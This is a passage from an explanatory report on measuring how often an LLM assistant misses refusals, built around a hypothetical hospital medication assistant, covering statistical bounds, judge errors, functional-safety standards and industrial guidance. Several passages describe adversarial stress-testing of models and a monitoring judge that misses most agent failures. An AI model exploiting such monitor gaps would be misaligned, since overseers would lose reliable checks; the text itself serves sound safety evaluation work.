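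If the test finds failures, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies to missed attacks. For *k* failures in *n* demands, the bound is the failure rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of producing *k* or fewer failures. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a test with one failure needs 473 demands, and a test with two needs 628, compared with 299 for a test with none. The tester should fix the size of the test beforehand, because extending it after each failure until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

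For the most serious topics, such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a pass mark of zero failures and tells developers to fix problems and test again until they reach it. This is sensible, but the 3/n bound no longer applies once developers have adjusted the assistant to the test prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* avoids this problem by dividing its data into three parts, one for developing improvements, one for choosing and certifying an improvement, and one for a final check. The hospital should likewise hold back some requests that the people adjusting the assistant never see.

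Kaur asks how much a clean test should change a person's mind. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, then 520 clean replies, one for each prompt in AdvBench, lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. Kaur applied this standard to eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

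A skilled search for failures can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a search succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. Finding nothing in that search is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in the comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A search that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however often it succeeds. For a real search, the success rates against safe and unsafe models are hard to know.

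### Twenty replies to the same request

Repeating a prompt increases *n*, but the twentieth reply adds much less information than the first reply to a new prompt, because replies to the same prompt tend to agree. If staff send 500 prompts 20 times each and see no failures in the 10,000 replies, the formula gives a bound of 0.03%, which is lower than the evidence supports.

Statisticians describe this agreement with the *intra-class correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if all the replies to a prompt are the same. For *m* replies per prompt,

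effective sample size = total replies / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 replies give only as much information as 10,000 / 10.5, or about 950, independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.31%. Repeating each prompt more times would barely help, because 500 prompts with this correlation can never give more information than 1,000 independent trials.

Measurements in other fields suggest that correlation between answers can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied the people that models name in their answers. It found a correlation of 0.258 over 20 repeats, so its 2,400 replies gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) contains maintenance questions for industrial equipment, with about 45 variants of each underlying rule. The correlation within rules was about 0.9, so the benchmark gave only as much information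 as about 130 independent questions.

A reworded prompt adds less information than a new one. Goh and colleagues used templates to turn 1,600 basic prompts into 33,600 harder ones, with 21 variants of each. If results for variants of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would be worth about 3,050 independent prompts. That is still a good test, but a much smaller one than it appears.

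The tester also has to estimate the correlation. When some replies fail, the clustered standard errors that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* can account for the correlation. Depending on its strength, they fall between the standard errors for fully independent replies and those for a single observation per group of questions. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that such methods understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation well. If no replies fail, the correlation can't be estimated at all, because every outcome is the same. The cautious approach is then to count each prompt once, which gives a bound of 0.6% for the 500 prompts.

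Repeating a request is still useful for finding borderline cases, but it can miss rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that an unsafe reply might have a chance of only one in a million, and ten replies would almost certainly not include it. To estimate an average failure rate, the hospital learns more from sampling one reply to each of many different requests, which is also closer to how nurses use the assistant.

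### Errors in the labels

Few hospitals can spare a pharmacist to read 3,000 replies, so staff will probably use an LLM judge to find the missed refusals. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real missed refusals that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of proper refusals that it correctly leaves unflagged. Both affect the measured rate, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula from 1978:

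true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 60 of 3,000 replies, or 2%, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.89, or 1.1%. That is about 34 missed refusals, of which the judge found 30. The other 30 flags were false alarms. If the specificity were 98%, the same 60 flags would give a corrected rate of zero.

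When failures are rare, the result therefore depends heavily on the specificity, which people have to estimate by labelling some replies by hand. With 200 hand-labelled proper refusals, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives an error of about ±1.5 percentage points from the specificity estimate alone, which is more than the 1.1% the hospital was trying to measure.

A better plan is for a pharmacist to read all 60 flagged replies, which takes an hour or two and removes the false alarms. To find the sensitivity, staff can collect known missed refusals, perhaps from a badly compressed build, and count how many the judge flags. This works only if the judge spots failures equally well in both builds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that any reuse of a judge's error rates requires this assumption. Kadadekar's audit gives some reason to doubt it, since an LLM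 judge and a simple phrase search disagreed widely on one compressed build.

Even good judges make too many errors to be used without correction when measuring how often refusals fail. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. If a judge were equally accurate on refusals and 1% of 3,000 replies were missed refusals, it would flag about 26 of the 30 real failures and wrongly flag about 95 proper refusals.

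A judge that flags no failures can mislead, because it may be missing them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures at all. Without human labels to show how much a judge misses, a count of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate. If staff knew that a judge caught 20% of missed refusals, 299 replies without a flag would rule out only rates above 5%, compared with rates above 1% for a judge that caught them all.

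Asking the judge again doesn't solve this problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. The ten ratings gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings would, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

### Comparing two versions

Staff often need to know whether a change, such as replacing a 16-bit build with an 8-bit one, makes the assistant worse. They need fewer requests to find out if they send both versions the same set, because neither version can then get an easier set by luck.

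The hospital's noise test used 400 pairs of requests, each with a clean and a noisy version. The assistant refused only the clean version in 22 pairs and only the noisy version in six. *McNemar's test* uses only these 28 pairs and leaves out the 372 in which both replies had the same label. If noise made no difference, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 0.4% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. The missed-refusal rate rose by 4 percentage points with noise, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 6.6. With a separate set of 400 requests for each condition, the interval would have been wider, from 0.6 to 7.4.

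The pairs also have to be independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared leading models on a large set of knowledge questions and found a typical correlation of only 0.001 within a subject. But each subject had about 859 questions, so even this correlation nearly doubles the number of questions needed.

To show that a new build is acceptable, staff first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest increase in missed refusals they would tolerate. They accept the build only if the data rule out a larger increase. Finding no significant difference between two builds doesn't show that they are equally safe, because a small enough test will rarely detect a difference even when one exists.

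Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point. In 400 pairs, the new build misses five refusals that the old one gave and gives four that the old one missed. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the miss rate could have risen by as much as 1.5 points at 95% confidence, so the staff can't accept the build yet. If they test 2,000 pairs and the counts are 25 and 20, the upper limit falls to 0.8 points and the build passes. Someone responsible for patients should set the margin, because an increase of one point means 73 more dangerous answers a year.

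### The chance of a year without failures

Administrators may care less about a percentage than about whether the assistant will give a dangerous answer during the year. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that the next *n* tasks all go right. Their method, HIP-LLM, adapts an approach that engineers use for systems such as those that protect nuclear reactors.

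The calculation is *Bayesian*, which means that it starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. In the simplest version, the assessor starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *N* clean demands, the probability that the next *n* are also clean is

(N + 1) / (N + n + 1).

After 2,995 demands without a failure, the assistant has a 99.3% chance of completing a day of 20 demands without one, but only a 29% chance of completing a year of 7,300. Even after this five-month test on the ward, a failure within a year is more likely than not.

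The starting belief has a large effect on the yearly figure. If the assessor starts as though one earlier demand had already failed, the 29% falls to about 8%. A slightly more optimistic start, equivalent to half a failure fewer, raises it to about 54%. HIP-LLM uses a range of starting beliefs and reports the range of results, a technique known as *imprecise probability*. For the hospital, a range of 8 to 54% would be less convenient than a single number but would better reflect the uncertainty.

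HIP-LLM also divides use into broad domains and narrower subdomains. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain and combines the rates using weights from the operational profile. Each estimate also draws on results from other subdomains in the same domain. This makes estimates more stable when tests are few, but it can make them misleading for rare requests. If the hospital has run a thousand tests about tablets and ten about painkiller patches, all without a failure, the tablet results will make the patches look safer than the ten tests alone justify.

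Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session. They exclude long conversations and agents that carry out connected steps. A nurse who keeps one conversation open for a 12-hour shift would violate both assumptions. The method also doesn't model scoring errors, which an uncorrected LLM judge would introduce.

### Whole conversations

One simple solution is to count each conversation as a single trial, which fails if any reply in it is a missed refusal. If 299 independent conversations pass, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a missed refusal. This calculation holds even if replies within a conversation influence one another.

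Multiplying the results for single replies gives a much weaker guarantee. If each reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the guaranteed chance that all 50 replies in a conversation are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by grouping similar stages of a conversation and modelling how the safety margin changes from one turn to the next. In its experiments on six models, observed safety was higher than the bounds. But the bounds depend on how accurate that model of the conversation is, and the method is much more complicated than counting conversations.

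A tester without real conversations has to generate some. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a framework called C3LLM, which links questions on related subjects in a network and samples paths through the network to use as conversations. An LLM judge labels the replies, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives upper and lower bounds on the share of conversations with a catastrophic answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had lower risks than the other models tested. In one cybercrime setting, the lower bound on DeepSeek-R1's share was above 70%. These models are now old, and the questions came from a hostile scenario, so the figures don't apply to a hospital ward.

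The bounds also apply only to conversations drawn from that network, and a nurse's conversation may look quite different. *Lumos* (2025) offers a programming language for writing down such a sampling scheme, so a reviewer can at least see exactly which conversations a bound covers.

The hospital may also want to know when refusals weaken. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested three-turn medical conversations and calculated how often an unsafe second reply followed a safe first one. It estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, keeping the three turns of each together. Treating the turns as separate observations would have been the same mistake as counting 20 replies to one prompt as 20 independent trials.

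### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

A model may behave well in a small trial and still fail once millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each request produces harmful behaviour, rather than only recording whether a reply was harmful. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one in a sample grows with the sample's size. They found that this growth follows a predictable pattern and used it to make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

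In a hypothetical example, the riskiest request among 100 has a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest among 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest among 10,000 would have about a 1% chance. The hospital could see this trend before any test reply failed. The 3/n bound would not show it, because it gives all 1,000 clean replies equal weight.

The forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the tested range and on future requests coming from the same source as the test requests. At the hospital, it would extend from 400 test requests to 7,300 demands a year, a factor of about 18, which is well within the range that Jones and colleagues covered. Forecasts seem most useful as warnings. A rising trend is a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring one can't replace the tests needed to support a claim of a low failure rate.

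### When use drifts from the profile

Suppose the assistant misses 0.1% of refusals about crushed tablets and 2% about doses above the prescribed limit. If tablets make up 90% of the demands, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

or about 21 dangerous answers a year. Then the hospital opens a pain clinic, and questions about doses rise to 40% of the demands. The overall rate becomes 0.86%, or about 63 dangerous answers a year, although nobody has touched the model.

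The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test, so it does not account for later changes in that mix. Under HIP-LLM, staff can enter new weights and recalculate, but only if the test covered every kind of request that now occurs. Reweighting cannot account for a new kind, such as questions about children after the ward starts to admit them. Similarly, a bound on conversations may not hold if nurses begin to have longer ones, and a forecast can fail if the new requests include riskier ones than the old trend implied.

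Staff can notice drift by classifying a random sample of requests every month and comparing the share of each type with its share in the test. They need to classify requests rather than only track the refusal rate, because that rate could stay steady if the model received more requests it should refuse but also missed more of them.

IMDA recommends repeating the tests after significant changes to an application, including changes to the model or system prompt, and updating them when users report problems the tests didn't cover. For scheduled reviews, it suggests a smaller subset of the original tests. A small subset can show that refusals have mostly stopped working, but it can easily miss a smaller decline. If the hospital's missed-refusal rate had risen from 0.1% to 1%, a subset of 50 demands would still show no missed refusals about 61% of the time.

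## What functional-safety standards would require of a refusal

Suppose the hospital's tests show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant complies with fewer than 1% of the requests it should refuse. An engineer who certifies emergency shutdown systems would still want to know why 1% is low enough, and what evidence besides the tests supports the figure.

Such engineers work in *functional safety*, which deals with the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, and committees use it as a model for standards in particular industries. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists emergency shutdown systems among the standard's applications, along with decision-support tools whose errors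 may affect safety. A medication assistant is such a tool.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the general part of IEC 61508, doesn't mention refusals by language models in its scope or contents list. Any conclusion about refusals drawn from the standard is therefore an inference. The hospital example tests that reasoning, but IEC 61508 might not apply there because medicine has its own rules.

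### From a hazard to an integrity level

The first main step is a *hazard and risk analysis*. The hospital's team lists what could go wrong in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and the draft also requires the team to consider deliberate harm. One entry might involve vincristine, a cancer drug that is given into a vein and is nearly always fatal if injected into the spine. A nurse who has confused two syringes could ask the assistant how to give it by the spinal route.

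The team then works out the *required risk reduction*. Suppose the question comes up once a year and, without any safeguard, answering it would kill the patient every time. If the hospital will tolerate one such death in 2,000 years, it must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000.

Engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives the order of priority in IEC 61508 as safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The pharmacy could supply vincristine only in infusion bags, which people are unlikely to mistake for a spinal injection. A refusal would count as a guard, and a warning label as information.

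*Allocation* divides the required risk reduction among the safeguards. If a pharmacist's check stops nine out of ten of these errors, it reduces the risk by a factor of 10, and the refusal has to supply the remaining factor of 200. The refusal may then fail on at most one demand in 200, or 0.5%. This division works only if the two safeguards fail independently, which requires that the pharmacist not rely on the assistant's answer.

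The target determines the *safety integrity level* (SIL), one of four grades of required dependability. A higher level means a lower permitted chance of failure, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes the scale the other way round.

| Level | Rare demands: permitted chance of failure on demand | Frequent demands: average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 11 to 114 years |
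| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

If the vincristine refusal could fail on no more than 0.5% of demands, it would need SIL 2. For a single system, IEC permits no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, the lowest failure probability in the SIL 4 band. It regards this as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

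The percentages apply only to functions needed no more than once a year. The ward's assistant receives 20 requests a day in total that it should decline, and for functions needed this often, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 permits fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At 7,300 such requests a year, the assistant could fail to decline no more than about one in 83,000.

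Ten missed refusals a year, a rate of 0.14%, would look like SIL 2 in the column for rare demands but would be over 100 times too many for SIL 1 in the column for frequent demands. Converting a missed-refusal rate into an integrity level therefore requires knowing how often the demands occur. If the hospital could tolerate ten dangerous answers a year and relied on refusals alone to stay within that limit, the assistant would fall outside the standard, which excludes functions that need less than SIL 1 and meet the tolerable risk by themselves.

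### Design, verification and changes

The software part of the draft sets out the work in sequence: safety requirements, architecture, detailed design, code, module tests, tests of the assembled software and validation. According to the contents list in IEC's software part, the supplier of a ready-made component also has to provide a *safety manual* and justify the claims in it.

The hospital could easily write the first document, which might require the assistant to decline any request to give vincristine by the spinal route and tell the nurse to call the pharmacy. But it couldn't divide this requirement among separate modules, because the model uses the same parameters to refuse dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones. Even the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found affects both over-refusals and missed refusals.

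*Verification* checks each stage of the work against the stage before it, while *validation* checks the finished system against its safety requirements. The hospital can validate a refusal by testing the complete assistant. It can't verify much, because there is no detailed design to check the model's weights against. The draft also sets new requirements for how independent the people who verify, validate and assess a system must be. For instance, the pharmacist who wrote the system prompt would be a poor choice to approve it.

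IEC (2010), the software part of the standard's second edition, also sets requirements for organisations that modify safety-related software. Before changing an ordinary program, its maintainers work out which modules the change could affect. They then return to the relevant design stage and repeat the necessary tests. If they change the screen colours, for example, they may be able to show that the dose calculation is unaffected.

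A language model has few such boundaries. Compression changes nearly every weight, and a new system prompt can affect every reply. The hospital would therefore have to repeat its refusal tests after either change, including tests for requests that seem unrelated to the change. If an outside provider can update the model without notice, the hospital can't control changes in the way the standard requires.

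### Why the standard wants more than a failure rate

When a valve sticks because a spring has worn out, engineers call it a *random hardware failure*, and they can estimate its rate from records of similar valves. A program that confuses milligrams with grams fails whenever the relevant input occurs. Every copy fails in the same way, so a second server running the same program gives no protection. TR 5469 repeats IEC 61508's definition of such a *systematic failure*: it follows deterministically from a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or other relevant factors can eliminate it.

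A missed refusal at temperature zero fits this definition well, because the model will probably answer the same dangerous request again. At higher temperatures the model samples its output at random, but the weights and settings fix the probabilities, which are the same for every copy of the build. Replacing the hardware won't improve them. The failure is therefore still best treated as systematic, although the word "deterministically" fits sampling awkwardly. A bit flip in the server's memory is a random hardware failure, which the standard already covers.

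The difference affects what evidence the hospital needs. According to the draft, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". IEC still allows an engineer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function if its development met all the standard's requirements. The 0.5% figure for vincristine would then rest largely on specifications, reviews and records, with a successful test as only one part of the evidence.

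The standard grades confidence in this kind of work as *systematic capability*, which also has four levels. Systematic capability is the extent to which a component's development guards against systematic failures. The new software part (IEC, 2025) clarifies that this is distinct from the integrity level, which is how dependable the safety function has to be. A language model might pass the hospital's tests for a SIL 2 function and still have no established systematic capability.

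Training leaves useful records, such as the data, software version, settings and evaluation results, but they don't show why the model should decline every wording of the vincristine question. TR 5469 notes that machine-learning developers rely less on a specification and more on observed data. It also warns that a model can be wrong about important cases missing from its training data, and that repeated exposure to common cases can bias it away from rare but real ones. A spinal vincristine request is such a rare case, and a hospital that downloads an open model usually can't check whether the safety training contained anything like it.

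Older parts of IEC 61508 offer little guidance. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the standard's position on AI from a table in the software part. That table covers AI as a technique for correcting faults in a running system and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. It has no entry for a trained model that performs the safety function itself.

### The case for statistical evidence

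Some engineers and statisticians object to this emphasis on process. Good specifications and reviews presumably prevent errors, but nobody can use them to calculate that a program will fail once in 200 demands. The IEC describes its requirements against systematic faults as based on industrial experience and judgement. A test on realistic requests at least measures the failure rate, which is what the hospital cares about.

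The objection also has a technical basis, because software can have a meaningful failure rate for a stated operational profile. A program's faults may stay the same, but the demands that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If 0.3% of realistic demands trigger a fault, the program's probability of failure per demand is 0.3%, even though each failure is deterministic.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* applies this idea to trained systems and proposes giving the AI a share of the permitted dangerous failures. For vincristine, the hospital might divide its 0.5% into 0.1% for speech recognition, 0.05% for the server and 0.35% for the model. The paper requires either that all the labels in the training data be correct or that the assessor be able to calculate the error probability well. The calculation must account for some errors mattering more than others and include confidence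 bounds. The paper also counts a right decision on an input from the wrong domain as an error. The earlier example of a refusal caused by an empty document search is comparable.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a framework that measures how often AI agents take unsafe actions, whether they wait for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt them. These measurements can provide evidence for a functional-safety analysis, according to the paper, but the framework isn't itself a functional-safety standard.

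IEC 61508 also allows some statistical evidence. An annex to part 7 of the second edition describes how a long record without failures can support claims about existing software. The record must cover a realistic mix of independent demands, and someone must be able to detect any failure. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* reports that the third edition revises the annex's treatment of such "proven in use" evidence and adds explanations and examples. A hospital could come close to meeting these conditions by testing requests from its own ward, one per conversation, and having pharmacists check the labels. Keeping the software unchanged for long enough would be harder.

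The classic limits on this approach come from two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Both dealt with extremely low failure rates, such as one in a billion hours for critical aircraft software. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini added that if an assessor starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, software that has run for a year without a failure has only about an even chance of running another year without one.

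These limits matter less for the vincristine refusal. About 600 clean, representative demands would support a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Since the question comes up only once a year, pharmacists would have to invent nearly all the test demands, and the result would depend on how well they imagined what a confused nurse would ask. SIL 1 for all the ward's demands together would take about 250,000 clean demands, or 34 years of use. Testing alone can therefore support a moderate target for a rare demand much more easily than even the lowest level for frequent ones.

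An assessor can also combine process evidence with test results, so the same results may leave her more confident in one model than in another. Suppose she considers only two possibilities, that a model misses one refusal in 1,000 or one in 100. She might give the lower rate a 90% chance for a model with good development records, but only a 10% chance for a build of unknown origin. If each model then handles 300 demands without a failure, her confidence in the lower rate rises to about 99% for the documented model but only to about 63% for the other.

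There is a strong case for including statistical evidence in the argument that a refusal is reliable. But it can't replace evidence about where the model came from and how it has been changed, especially when the test requests are invented.

### Classes of AI and levels of use

TR 5469 addresses how trained models differ from ordinary software. It is a report and sets no requirements, and its scope, definitions and contents list don't mention refusals. Its list of abbreviations includes image-recognition networks and older statistical classifiers, but not language models. Applying it to the hospital is again an inference.

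The report sorts AI components in two ways. The *technology class* depends on whether engineers have methods for making the component safe:

- Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that doesn't fully meet those standards, but for which they can identify additional methods that provide the necessary properties.
- Class III covers AI for which they know of no sufficient set of methods.

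The *usage level* depends on what the component does. The hospital examples in the table are inferences.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | The refusal alone stops a dangerous answer |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model flags requests and a pharmacist decides |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model writes code for an infusion pump's cut-off |
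| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that can't decide automatically | A model writes code for a dose warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Bad advice gives the pharmacist more errors to catch |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A model answers questions about staff rotas |

The same model can thus fall under different levels, depending on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital stops counting refusals as a safeguard and relies on the pharmacist's check instead, the assistant moves from A1 to C. It doesn't reach D, because its bad answers still affect how often the pharmacist has to catch an error.

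The boundary between levels C and D can be unclear. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to plant operators. The paper assigns the AI to level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. That separation is sensible, but if a wrong prediction leads operators to leave a leak alone, the shutdown system may have to act more often, and level C would seem to fit better.

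*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler grid for language models used in engineering work. It combines four levels of autonomy with three levels of impact to give four levels of risk. Impact corresponds to the severity of possible harm, and autonomy to how easily a person can intervene. The draft safety analysis at Idaho National Laboratory would probably count as supervised work, because the model wrote a document and experts checked it. The grid helps an organisation decide how much checking a use needs, but the technology classes are still needed to establish whether engineers have methods that would make a refusal dependable.

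No standard assigns a language model's refusal to a class. TR 5469 lists five problems with checking AI systems: the lack of a prior specification, behaviour that can't be separated from the rest of the system, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. Refusals have all five problems to some degree. Class III therefore seems the natural starting point, and a developer who wanted class II would have to name methods that overcome these problems. A small, separate classifier with one narrow task would have a better chance of qualifying for class II.

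For AI that can't meet existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: gathering data, deriving a model from it and using the model to produce outputs. Each stage needs its own acceptance criteria. For a refusal, the developer would hold most of the evidence on the safety examples and the training, and the hospital would hold the evidence on compression, sampling settings and server load, so the full argument would need evidence from both.

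### The unfinished standards

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440. According to *New Work Item Proposal*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the second part contains guidance and the third contains examples. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning.

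TS 22440 still appears unfinished as of autumn 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The October 2026 hydrogen paper also describes the specification as under development.

This delay affects the new edition of IEC 61508, whose draft covers class I software directly and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, the draft applies integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. If assessors place a language model in class III, the hospital could certify the server and still have no recognised way to certify the refusal. The standard's software part doesn't provide one, because IEC limits that part's treatment of AI to references to outside guidance.

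The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, remains in force. IEC put the draft of the third edition to a vote in February 2025. The final text of the software part was formally registered on 1 June 2026, with circulation planned for 24 August, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3* from DPS, Albania's standards body. Voting on the general part closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, but its *Standards Development* page dates the earlier draft vote a year late, to early 2026, so the forecast may be out of date. The provisions on AI in the final text could also differ from those in the draft.

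### Harm without a fault

A car's camera may fail to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky even though every component works as designed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of harm under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. The cause is a *functional insufficiency*, a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. The bright sky is a *triggering condition*, which turns that insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

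The standard's central idea fits most missed refusals better than IEC 61508 does, although it wasn't written for language models. When the assistant explains how to crush a slow-release tablet, the server and software may both be working correctly. The insufficiency is in what the model learned, and the triggering condition could be an abbreviation, a lost word or an hour of earlier conversation.

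ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, and they search for unknown hazards through analysis and testing. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the hospital example, the use of "MST" in place of "slow-release morphine" might be a known hazard. Staff could have the software expand the abbreviation before the model receives it. The noise test described earlier would help them find hazards they don't yet know about.

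The fit is imperfect. A camera's designers can say fairly precisely what counts as a lorry, whereas the hospital first has to write rules for what the assistant should decline. There are also far more possible triggering conditions in language than anyone could list, and when outputs are sampled randomly, each may cause a missed refusal only occasionally. The argument about remaining risk still requires a measured failure rate.

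ISO 21448 would not remove the need for ordinary functional safety. Whatever the model had learned, the hospital would still need protection against faults such as a bit flip, a crashed document search or a server that loads the wrong build. It could record failures caused by faults separately from missed refusals that occurred without a fault, and note the triggering condition for each of those refusals. If most of the conditions recorded after a year of use were still new to the staff, a large share of the hazards would probably remain unknown, and the hospital would have little basis for calling the remaining risk acceptable.

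## Rules for industrial plants, medicine, transport and the European market

Functional-safety standards are mostly voluntary until a regulator or a contract makes them binding. An engineer who wants to use a language model in an industrial plant, medicine or transport must therefore also know what the authority in that field will accept. Authorities differ widely on how much a language model may decide, and none of the rules and proposals below sets a maximum rate of missed refusals.

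### Industrial plants

*Operational technology*, or OT, means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the gates of a dam or the pumps of a water plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the plainest official advice on using language models in OT. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, and ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote it with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

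According to the guidance, AI systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies use "safety" only for functional safety, which covers decisions such as whether to stop an overheating turbine but not concerns such as offensive chatbot language.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and because it can invent plausible but false information that operators then act on. Elsewhere they mention that engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output, that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions, and that it may respond too slowly for a control system. They also mention that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They cite no failure rates, so the advice rests on engineering judgement.

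The guidance doesn't discuss refusals, but its wording readily extends to them. If a technician asks a plant's assistant how to bypass a pressure switch, and the plant relies on the model to refuse, the model is making a safety decision. An operator who follows the guidance can leave the model's refusals on but shouldn't count them as a safety function.

The agencies accept other uses, which they sort by the Purdue Model. This common scheme divides a plant into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. At levels 0 to 3, the agencies mostly expect predictive models that do one narrow task, such as spotting a failing pump. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they might improve workflows using data exported from the control network. The examples for level 1 include small pre-trained models that help maintain a known safe state. The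 agencies therefore object to unreliable decisions but don't reject all machine learning near safety equipment.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also advise keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to use it. The Accelerator Assistant at Berkeley gives a language model a more direct role than the agencies describe as typical, but an operator approves every change to a setting.

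Operators should also know a system's ratio of false alarms to true ones. At the imaginary hospital, an over-refusal rate of 1% would mean that about half of the refusals nurses see are mistakes. If only one request in 1,000 at a power plant were dangerous, the same rate would produce ten needless refusals for every justified one.

The guidance is voluntary, so the plant's owner decides whether to follow it, within the rules of its industry. The owner can also use it in negotiations with suppliers. For example, the agencies want AI vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice. A contract could also require the vendor to tell the owner when a new version refuses dangerous requests less often.

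### Medical devices in the United States

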